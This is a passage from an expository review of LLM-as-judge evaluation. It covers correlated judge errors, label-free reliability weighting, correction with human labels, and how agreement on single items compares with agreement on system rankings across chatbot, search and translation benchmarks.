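The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the nine judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

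The result was similar when the judges compared responses from RewardBench. The panel was worth 2.0 votes and reached 92.7% accuracy, while the best single judge reached 95.5%. Finding the best judge takes labelled examples, so a developer who has none might still do better with a panel than with a judge picked at random. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Human raters' errors are less correlated than the judges', and Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be worth between four and six votes on the sentence tasks.

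In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same kind of sentence data and found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. They also found that the spread of the judges' votes matched the spread of human labels about as well as the labels of two to four randomly chosen people did.

Most tasks in both studies involved classifying sentences, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of chatbot responses. Their main panel of five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, was worth 3.5 independent votes. They also tested three of the strongest models available, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Mixing developers did not help much, since strong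 models from different developers shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did.

Strong and weak models shared few errors. Combining six strong judges with five weak ones doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strongest judges alone was more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. On a set of safety-related pairs, where the strong models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two redundant members of a panel of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones could raise the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

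Letting AI judges read each other's reviews doesn't seem to make them more reliable. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which eight AI models reviewed 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Their combined ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the combined ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

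Correlated errors also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 prompts, their 1,000 votes are not independent. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of treating them as independent, using repeated samples of 100 response pairs. In one category of RewardBench, a significance test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair of responses once found one in 52%. In 28% of samples, only the first test found a significant difference. That share was 22% in a category about factual accuracy, and at most 2% in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Averaging the votes on each prompt first, then treating the prompts as the sample, corrects the problem.

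All of these studies count errors on single items, but leaderboards suffer when judges share a bias towards a system. Suppose each judge's bias towards a system has a standard deviation of four percentage points. Averaging nine judges with unrelated biases would reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points. If the biases were as correlated as the errors in Kohli's sentence task, it would fall only to 2.7 points, and adding more judges could not bring it below 2.5. Athene-70B's popularity in JuStRank suggests that judges do share some biases.

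### Estimating each judge's reliability without labels

A plain average gives every judge the same weight, though some are much better than others. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* extends the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the systems' strengths and the judges' reliability together. Each judge gets a discrimination parameter *d*, which can be thought of as multiplying the difference in strength between two systems:

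P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*d*(*b* − *a*))).

Suppose A leads B by 0.85. A judge with a *d* of 0.2 would prefer A 54% of the time, compared with 70% for a *d* of 1 and 85% for a *d* of 2. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths and values of *d* that make all the observed verdicts most likely. The more closely a judge's verdicts fit a consistent ranking, the higher its *d* and the more its verdicts count. The framework needs no human labels. On several benchmarks, it agreed better with human preferences than methods that weight all judges equally, and it needed less data.

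The judges' verdicts alone don't determine the scale of the strengths or the direction of the ranking. Doubling every *d* and halving every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary, though this doesn't affect the ranking. Reversing the sign of every strength and every *d* also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it reverses the ranking. The method therefore has to assume that the judges tend to prefer better answers.

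Shared bias is a bigger problem. If system A's true strength is *a* but every judge treats it as *a* + 0.5, the verdicts are the same as unbiased judges would give a stronger system. The fitted strength will be *a* + 0.5, however many verdicts there are. A more elaborate model could give each judge a separate bias towards each system, but it could only estimate how far each judge departs from the others, so the estimate of A's strength would still include the bias they share.

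The weighting can even make the ranking worse. Suppose four judges favour long answers and a fifth does not. Because the four agree, the fitted ranking will tend to follow their preference. The fifth judge's verdicts will fit this ranking poorly, so its *d* will be low even if it is the only one that agrees with people. More data will then make the wrong ranking look more certain. The framework's description notes this danger for any method that makes wrong assumptions about its judges.

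Kohli's panel provides a test of a similar approach, the Dawid–Skene method of 1979, which estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement between raters. On the main sentence task, the method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Its best result closed about a tenth of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy, which requires labels, did no better overall. Reweighting can reduce a bad judge's influence but can't add information that none of the judges have.

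### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small set of human labels can reveal a bias that the judges share. The usual method, prediction-powered inference, combines many cheap AI verdicts with a few human ones to estimate what humans would have said about every item. The first judge in the opening example, which makes all its errors against A, illustrates this method.

1. The judge compares A and B on 10,000 prompts and prefers A on 45.2% of them.
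2. People compare the systems on another 500 prompts, chosen at random from the same source, and prefer A on 53.0%.
3. The judge compares the systems on the same 500 prompts and prefers A on 43.4%. On this sample, it underrates A by 9.6 points.
4. Adding the 9.6 points to the judge's original 45.2% gives a corrected win rate of 54.8%, so A ranks first.

The corrected win rate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the expected value of the correction equals the judge's bias. It can also be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. With 500 human labels, the standard deviation of A's estimated win rate is 2.2 percentage points using the labels alone and 1.4 points using the corrected estimate. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the difference between the judge's verdicts and the humans', which varies less from sample to sample than the human verdicts do.

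With a worse judge, the same procedure would make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The judge with 65% accuracy and random errors disagrees with humans so often that the difference between its verdicts and theirs varies more than the human verdicts do. Correcting its win rate would give a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so it would be better to ignore the judge. The solution is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate. With the weight that minimizes the variance, this average is never less precise than the human-only estimate. The best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.3 for this judge and 0.8 for the other one.

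The benefit of combining AI and human verdicts depends on ρ, the correlation between the two on single instances. If AI verdicts are unlimited and free, the variance of the combined estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate. A developer can therefore cut the number of human labels by a fraction ρ² without losing precision.

| Judge | Ranks A and B correctly without correction? | ρ | Human labels saved |
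|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, errors only against A | No | 0.82 | 67% |
| 65% accurate, random errors | Yes, with enough prompts | 0.30 | 9% |

Once there are labels to correct it, a judge with a consistent bias is much more useful than one with random errors, even if the bias produces the wrong leaderboard. A consistent bias is easy to estimate and subtract, whereas random errors on single prompts make each label less informative about the other prompts. High system-level agreement therefore doesn't show that a judge will greatly reduce the number of labels needed. A developer who plans to correct the judge should choose one with a high instance-level correlation.

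Noisy votes reduce the saving too. Suppose a judge always picks the answer that most people would prefer, while each human voter does so only 75% of the time. The correlation between the judge's choices and the human votes is then about 0.50, so even a perfect judge saves only a quarter of the votes. If the developer knew in advance that the judge was perfect, no votes would be necessary. The correction doesn't assume this, so the developer still needs many votes to establish how accurate the judge is.

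### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when human and AI verdicts are both binary, such as "correct" or "incorrect", no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts can save more than a share ρ² of the labels. They also show that ρ² is at most one half when the system is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging it, so the judge can then save at most half the labels. Developers often face this situation with a new model that may be better than any available judge.

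The formal condition is that the judge's verdicts match the human ones at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. This limits how many labels the judge can save. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90. In the best case, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and mistakenly flags ten right ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. ρ² is then 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. If the judge misses some wrong answers but still makes ten errors in total, half of its flags are still false alarms, and it flags fewer real errors. If it makes more than ten errors, false alarms outnumber real errors among its flags.

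High agreement does not guarantee any saving. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks a random 95% of its answers as correct will match the human verdict on 90.5% of them and give the system exactly the right average score. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so ρ is 0 and the judge saves nothing.

The theorem fits tasks where an answer is right or wrong and judging it is about as hard as producing it. It often doesn't apply to win rates. The 90% judge in the opening example matches humans more often than A wins, so the condition fails, and its saving of 67% doesn't contradict the theorem. Dorner and colleagues still found possible savings below half for every model when GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of answers. On MMLU, possible savings exceeded half only when one of the strongest models judged the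 much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies that applied the correction to language-model judges also found savings of less than half.

If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system, the limit on savings rises to three-quarters of the labels. This can happen with weaker systems, or with tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no consistently increased the savings on MMLU, though they stayed below half when the system was better than the judge. Better sampling, such as dividing the prompts into groups and labelling some from each, may help a little more.

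Halving the number of labels is worthwhile, but the developer still needs many. For a system with a true win rate of 52%, a judge that saves half would reduce the number of reliable verdicts needed from about 1,700 to about 850. The developer also needs labels for each new system, because a judge's bias towards one system is a poor guide to its bias towards another. A correction estimated on last year's models could push a new model's score in the wrong direction.

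A developer who already has many human labels can use them to train a better judge. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its own votes and reports that it predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than strong general-purpose models such as GPT-5. Better predictions on single pairs should let a correction save more human labelling. But a correction is still needed, since the reward model could be biased towards a new system whose style is rare in the votes it learned from.

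## How far apart are the two levels when both are measured?

The first results on AI judges showed high agreement at both levels. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with human votes on more than 80% of single comparisons, excluding ties. The AlpacaEval and Arena Hard leaderboards reproduced Arena's ranking almost perfectly. But these results came from different prompts, responses and voters, so comparing them doesn't show how much one judge's agreement changes between levels.

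The leaderboard correlations also depend heavily on the judge. Gao and colleagues had 12 language models compare the same 18 systems on Arena Hard's prompts, then ranked the systems with the Bradley–Terry model. The ρ with Arena's ranking was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for the weakest judge, an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The correlation also varied with the prompts. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge, ρ was 0.84 on Arena Hard's prompts and 0.49 on AlpacaEval's.

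### Search engines and human assessors

Researchers who evaluate search engines measured both levels long before AI judges existed. They use test collections of documents, queries and human labels for which documents are relevant to each query. A search engine scores well if it places relevant documents near the top of its results. People often disagree about relevance, so using different assessors might change how the engines rank.

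Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, measured agreement at both levels at NIST, the US government agency that runs the TREC search-engine evaluations. For the TREC-4 collection, two extra assessors relabelled up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents per query. Two assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. But the rankings of search engines based on different assessors' labels had an average τ of 0.94.

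*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that an independent set of labels for TREC-6 gave a τ of 0.90 with the official ranking and a κ of 0.52 with the official labels. About 95% of system pairs therefore stayed in the same order, although the assessors agreed only moderately on single documents. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives an average τ of 0.96 for question-answering systems marked by different people. None of these comparisons involved an AI judge, so a large gap between the levels isn't unique to AI.

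Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on a newer collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019. Its queries are short, with no description of what the searcher wanted, and assessors choose between four grades of relevance. Eight search researchers relabelled the documents, with two researchers on each query. The overlap between assessors was only 0.15, but τ was still 0.90.

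Some systems nevertheless did much worse under the new labels. Closed-source language models, and systems trained to imitate them, often fell in the ranking. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on this collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. τ can stay high despite large changes like these. Among 30 systems, one could fall from first place to 23rd and τ would still be 0.90 if the others kept their order.

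### AI judges of search results

Language models now do much of this labelling. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* notes that earlier studies typically found a τ above 0.85 between rankings based on AI labels and those based on human labels, even though the AI judges tended to give higher grades.

*A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (2025) compared AI judges submitted by different research teams. Most had a similar τ, but their κ varied widely. For judges like these, choosing the one with the highest κ would do little to improve the system ranking.

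How closely the system rankings agree also depends on the measure used to score the search engines. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work on Portuguese collections in which AI and human labels disagreed on single documents but gave similar rankings on some measures. These included nDCG, which gives more credit for highly relevant results near the top, and MRR, which depends on the position of the first relevant result. The rankings were not similar for the share of the top ten results that were relevant, or for the share of all relevant documents that appeared in the top ten, so the same labels can be good enough to rank search engines on one measure but not on another.

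Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a case in which system-level agreement almost disappeared. They had Gemini models judge the results of eight working search systems, seven of which used language models, and six artificial systems built from the human labels. The best artificial system ranked documents exactly by their human grades, and the others swapped some of the top results with some of the bottom ones.

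On the 2019 collection, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a κ of 0.46 with the human assessors on binary labels ("relevant" or "not relevant"). That κ is typical for the task, but the model's τ was only 0.08. Sorting the system pairs by type, using the scores Balog and colleagues published, shows where the judge went wrong.

| Systems compared | Number of pairs | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
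| Two working systems | 28 | 26 |
| Two artificial systems | 15 | 12 |
| One of each | 48 | 11 |

For the working systems alone, τ would be 0.86. The judge failed because it ranked all seven systems that used language models above every artificial one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best artificial system scored 0.89 under the human labels and 0.86 under the judge's. The best working system scored 0.75 under the human labels and 0.95 under the judge's. Balog and colleagues conclude that AI judges are strongly biased towards search systems that use language models.

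The test's design may explain some of this reversal, because the same human labels determined both the artificial systems' results and their scores. Parry and colleagues estimate that human assessors' rankings would reach only about 0.81 on this collection when scored against other people's labels. A second group of people would therefore probably have given the best artificial system a lower score too, though they might still have ranked it first.

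Developers can also exploit a judge's preferences. Balog and colleagues describe a search system built to do well with a publicly known AI judge. It came fifth when the AI judge did the labelling and 28th when people did.

### Five judges on the same Arena votes

Most comparisons between AI leaderboards and Arena use different prompts for the judges and the voters. Han and Kim instead gave their five judges the same responses that Arena's users had voted on between April and July 2025. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

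Before collecting the verdicts for their main results, Han and Kim registered a prediction based on the common view that judges are poor on single items but good at ranking systems. They expected the median κ to be below 0.6 and the median τ to be above 0.8. The median κ was 0.22, as they predicted, but the median τ was only 0.67.

The last two columns of the table cover the 23 pairs of systems for which human voters had a clear favourite. A judge had a clear favourite if the win rate it gave one of the systems differed significantly from 50%.

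| Judge | κ | τ | Pairs with a clear favourite | Same favourite as the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges each put two in the wrong order, Sonnet and Opus each put six, and Luna put 15. Luna was right about only half of the pairs in which it clearly favoured one system, so its confidence did not predict whether it agreed with the voters.

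The low κ is partly due to noise in the single human votes and partly due to how Han and Kim calculated it. They left out human votes for a tie but allowed the judges to give ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The judges gave ties in 12% to 22% of comparisons.

More verdicts would not have solved the weaker judges' problem. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 verdicts for each pair of systems and checked whether at least 95% of the samples favoured the same system as the full set of human votes. Sonnet failed this test on six of the 23 clear pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On these pairs, the judge's win rate either favoured the wrong system or was too close to 50% to pass.

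### Which developers' systems the judges favoured

Han and Kim also compared the judges' scores with the voters' scores for each developer's systems, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 percentage points higher than the voters did. The voters ranked Anthropic's three systems last, so this preference could explain much of the difference between Luna's ranking and theirs. Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems by 10 and 7 points. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh.

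Judges that favoured their own developer's systems didn't always produce bad rankings. Flash-Lite, a Google model, favoured Google's systems by 15.5 points and OpenAI's by 12.5, but it was one of the two best judges. Google and OpenAI made the four systems that the voters ranked highest, so Flash-Lite mostly exaggerated a preference that the voters already had. JuStRank found a similar effect in some judges, which it called decisiveness. Haiku also favoured Google's and OpenAI's systems, but scored its own developer's systems 10 points lower than the voters did.

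All five judges scored the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, so a panel of these judges would have the same bias. The majority vote of the five had a τ of 0.78, lower than that of either of the two best judges alone.

The larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the smaller one did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. A low τ with Arena's voters does not necessarily mean a judge is bad at recognising correct answers.

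### Checking one judge with another

A developer with no human labels might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheapest judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's clear favourites matched the voters' favourites. When two judges had the same clear favourite, it matched the voters' favourite 90% of the time.

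The whole improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite had the same favourite on all 23 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other gained nothing. Each of them shared a clear favourite with Luna on only eight pairs, and that favourite matched the voters' choice on seven. The other 15 pairs had no conclusion.

A developer can take disagreement between judges as a warning that at least one is unreliable, but it doesn't show which one. Agreement doesn't prove that either judge is right.

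### What nine systems can and can't establish

The main result depends on only five judges, whose settings differed. Opus and Sonnet used a low level of reasoning, while Luna ran with reasoning turned off and might have done better with it on. Without Luna, the median τ rises to 0.78, still slightly below the threshold of 0.8. Han and Kim had also planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing the results for the three Anthropic models.

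Nine systems are also too few to distinguish bias from random error using τ. Han and Kim modelled what would happen if each judge kept the same agreement rate and number of ties but made its errors at random. Every judge's actual τ was within the range the model produced. The evidence of bias comes from the comparison between developers, which uses hundreds or thousands of verdicts for each figure. The human ranking is uncertain too. Ten of the 33 system pairs that voters compared directly had no clear winner, so even a perfect judge might not have reached a τ of 1.

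The study covers only votes for one of the two responses, and it tests the judges with only one prompt. It shows that some reasonably capable judges don't rank systems well, but it can't establish a typical τ for AI judges.

### Are the most accurate judges the best at ranking?

In Han and Kim's results, judges with a higher κ never had a lower τ. If this were always true, developers could choose a judge for a leaderboard by testing it on single comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested this idea by ranking their 12 judges in three ways:

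1. **By leaderboard:** each judge ranked a set of systems, and Gao and colleagues measured how well its ranking matched Arena's.
2. **By accuracy:** each judge chose between pairs of responses with human labels, and Gao and colleagues counted how often it chose the same response as the human.
3. **By leaderboard, using the labelled pairs:** Gao and colleagues turned the human labels into one ranking of systems and the judge's verdicts into another, then measured how well the two matched.

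The third method is needed because the first two use different data. If those two rank the judges differently, the cause could be the change of level or the change of prompts and systems. AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, records both the human verdict and the system behind each response, so Gao and colleagues could use it for the second and third methods.

Gao and colleagues ranked the judges by accuracy on AlpacaFarm and by leaderboard on the same data, and the two orders differed substantially. But the leaderboard order was very similar on AlpacaFarm and Arena, even though the prompts and systems were different. The order of the judges therefore depended more on whether Gao and colleagues averaged the verdicts into a ranking of systems than on which dataset they used.

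This makes sense because a ranking depends on which systems a judge's errors favour, and JuStRank's results pointed the same way.

Some accuracy tests are more useful than others for choosing a leaderboard judge. Gao and colleagues also used LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction. The judges' order on its natural examples matched the leaderboard orders more closely than their order on its adversarial examples did. The adversarial responses didn't come from real systems, so they may test for errors that rarely affect a leaderboard.

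These results come from 12 judges, many of them small and now outdated, so they don't rule out a closer relationship among current models. Han and Kim's judges differed greatly in how well they matched voters, which makes κ and τ more likely to rank them in the same order. Gao and colleagues also found that agreement with Arena fell sharply for systems of similar quality.

### Human and AI ratings of 25 models

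The two levels can also be compared trait by trait. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 151 people and a panel of three AI judges rated the same 300 responses for five traits. The table shows their agreement on single responses as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if the raters always give the same score and falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores. The last column shows the ordinary correlation between their average ratings of each model.

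| Trait | Single responses (ICC) | Model averages (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The two columns use different measures, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact gap between the levels. But the gap clearly varies by trait. Humans and judges agreed much less about the boldness of single responses than about their verbosity, yet they agreed slightly more about which models were bold than about which were verbose. With only 25 models, that slight difference could be due to chance.

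Averaging produced correlations far below the near-perfect ones of the chatbot leaderboards. One reason is noise in the human ratings, since the median model had only 37 ratings. The estimated reliability of the models' average ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 depending on the trait, so even a perfect judge might reach a correlation of only about 0.56 to 0.79. Selecting the 300 responses to cover a wide range of AI scores may have had the opposite effect, since a wider range tends to raise correlations.

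The judges also seemed to rate some traits differently from people. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with average response length in words, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Part of this difference may come from sample size, because the judges rated all 2,500 responses and people rated fewer. But a judge that relies mainly on length could rank models by verbosity fairly well and still misjudge long responses whose length people think is justified.

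### Agreement between AI judges

Some studies report agreement between AI judges without comparing any of them with humans. For *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges score 23 models on Brazilian examinations for entry to the judiciary. Every pair of AI judges had a τ of about 0.90 or higher. No human examiners marked the responses, and Pires and colleagues warn that judges who agree may still be wrong.

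AI judges also agree with each other more about models than about single responses. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. They repeated this at 11 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The average ρ between two judges' rankings of the models was 0.99. The average correlation between two judges' scores on single responses was 0.72, and the ICC was 0.67.

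The models varied widely in quality, which helps explain the near-perfect ρ. Eight of the 32 were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. They averaged about 3 out of 10, while models trained to reason averaged about 6. Any competent judge should tell these groups apart. Song and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.72 separately for each model's responses, so the large differences between models could not raise it.

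The judges tended to agree less about better models. The correlation between two judges' scores was 0.81 for base models and 0.76 for reasoning models at the lowest temperature. For DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average score, it was 0.62. This is a problem when using the scores to distinguish between good responses.

Song and colleagues think much of the agreement comes from shared habits, such as rewarding confident and well-formatted text. In one example, a model wrote an investment pitch for a company that planned to sell school tutoring in China, a kind of business the government had banned in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3. When the judges first had to recall relevant facts and write their own scoring criteria, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

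Agreement fell sharply when each judge wrote its own criteria. For DeepSeek-R1's responses, the average correlation was only 0.22. Giving the judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) raised it to 0.54, even though each judge still decided what the headings meant. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers may mistake agreement produced by a shared scoring form for shared judgement. But judges with different criteria are partly measuring different things, so we should expect some loss of agreement. Without human scores, the experiment can't show which method was more accurate.

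In studies that measured both, AI judges usually agree with each other more than with people. In the 25-model study, the ICC between AI judges ranged from 0.31 for deference to 0.82 for guardedness, and it was higher than the ICC between judges and humans for all five traits. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test collection for search engines, shows the same pattern. Its κ was 0.63 to 0.91 for pairs of AI assessors, 0.55 to 0.73 for pairs of people, and mostly 0.41 to 0.60 for a person paired with an AI. The AI figures are high partly because some pairs were the same model with two different prompts.

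Even when AI judges all agree, they can be poor predictors of a human vote. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which 12 AI judges assessed 1,460 comparisons. When all 12 chose the same response, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Some of those voters may have made unusual choices, but the figure is far below what the judges' agreement with each other would suggest.

### What a smooth leaderboard can hide

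A leaderboard can look precise even when the verdicts behind it are hard to explain. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena Hard by asking four judges to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If the judges had followed these criteria consistently, the five scores should have predicted most of their overall verdicts.

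The criteria left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 71% unexplained with reasoning and about 90% without it. The judges also had trouble separating the criteria. The rank correlation between scores on most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, so a system that did well on one nearly always did well on the others.

Feuer and colleagues then converted the verdicts into ratings using Arena Hard's version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives strong preferences three times as much weight as weak ones. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation, so the ratings looked almost perfectly consistent even though the individual verdicts had not changed.

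Averaging is supposed to remove variation between prompts, so this increase doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong. A good judge might also give more weight to correctness on a maths problem and to style on a poem, which would make its overall verdicts harder to predict from a single formula. Feuer and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human ones. Their results show that smooth ratings are not evidence that the judge followed its instructions on individual responses.

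The Bradley–Terry model can also hide contradictions between comparisons. Suppose a judge prefers system A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time over the same number of prompts. The model gives all three systems equal strength and predicts an even split in every comparison. The ratings alone would suggest that the judge has no preference between the systems, even though it has a clear preference in every pair.

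## Does a high ranking correlation hold for models of similar quality?

A developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one is usually looking for a small improvement. But most of a leaderboard's τ comes from pairs of systems with much larger differences in quality. When the systems range from weak to strong, most pairs are far apart, and a judge needs little skill to rank those pairs correctly.

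The nine systems below fall into three groups, with human ratings on Arena's scale.

| Group | Human order and ratings | Judge's order |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A 1300, B 1290, C 1280 | B, C, A |
| Middling | D 1200, E 1190, F 1180 | E, D, F |
| Weak | G 1100, H 1090, I 1080 | I, G, H |

The judge correctly orders every pair of models from different groups but only four of the nine pairs within groups, so its τ depends on which pairs we count.

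| Pairs counted | Number of pairs | In the human order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points apart | 9 | 4 | −0.11 |
| Up to 120 points apart | 27 | 22 | 0.63 |
| All | 36 | 31 | 0.72 |

A judge that recognised the three groups and drew lots within each would get a τ of 0.75 on average. In general, if there are no ties and *f* is the share of pairs that are close,

τ = *f* × τ(close pairs) + (1 − *f*) × τ(distant pairs).

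Here *f* is a quarter, so τ would still be 0.5 if the judge got every close pair wrong.

Researchers can therefore raise τ by adding a few outdated models, without improving the judge. Balog and colleagues warn about this in search-engine evaluation, where competitions include dozens of very different systems but practitioners mostly compare a few strong ones, or small variations on one. In their own experiment, however, variety lowered τ because the judge was biased towards one of the two kinds of system.

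### Translation metrics at two levels

Researchers at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) have tested automatic translation scores against human ratings every year since 2007. They measure agreement on whole systems and on segments, which are single sentences or short passages. In 2025 the organisers tested general-purpose language models alongside older metrics, most of which compare a translation with a human one. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report very different results at the two levels in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

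The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how humans and the judge order each pair of systems and how certain each ordering is. Ordering two nearly tied systems differently from humans therefore lowers a judge's score only slightly. The segment-level measure compares different systems' translations of the same source text, so it is a form of within-prompt agreement. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs. Judges can share a rank if the organisers found no statistically significant difference between them.

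| Judge or metric | System level (rank) | Segment level (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.730 (7) | 0.176 (38) |

YiSi-1 measures similarity of meaning to a human translation, while chrF counts shared strings of letters. Both beat every language model at the segment level. Llama 4 Maverick scored below a baseline that never sees the translation (0.193) but ranked systems moderately well.

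The comparison isn't quite fair, because YiSi-1 and chrF used a human translation as a reference and GPT-4.1 did not. Giving a human translation to TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 model, raised its segment-level score from 0.499 to 0.549 but its system-level score only from 0.833 to 0.846.

Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising. The 2025 texts were fewer, longer and harder than in earlier years. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports the opposite result. On 24,000 translated segments in ten languages, AI judges agreed with human ratings significantly better than older metrics did. So it isn't settled which tools are best on segments, and a system-level score can't show which are. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition for judging translated speech, also scores agreement on segments and systems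 separately.

The WMT organisers deliberately chose about 20 systems of widely varying quality for each language pair. GPT-4.1 ranked 84.9% of system pairs in the same order as humans did (τ of about 0.70), but that average doesn't show how well it ranked the systems closest in quality.

### How two bad systems can produce a high correlation

Until 2014, WMT used Spearman's ρ to compare metrics with human ratings at the system level. It then switched to Pearson's r, because ρ heavily penalised metrics for swapping systems with almost the same score. But Pearson's r is very sensitive to outliers. If the automatic and human scores of 20 systems are unrelated, adding one system that is ten standard deviations worse than the rest on both raises Pearson's r from 0 to 0.83. Kendall's τ rises only to about 0.10, because the new system adds 20 pairs, all correctly ordered, to the existing 190.

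In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found cases nearly this extreme in WMT's 2019 results. They recalculated the correlations without the systems whose human scores were unusually far from the median. For translation from English to German, this removed two of the 22 systems.

| Metric | Pearson's r, all systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
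| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU, the standard metric for many years, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation. YiSi-2 compares the translation directly with the source text. Its correlation of 0.92 came entirely from giving low scores to two bad systems.

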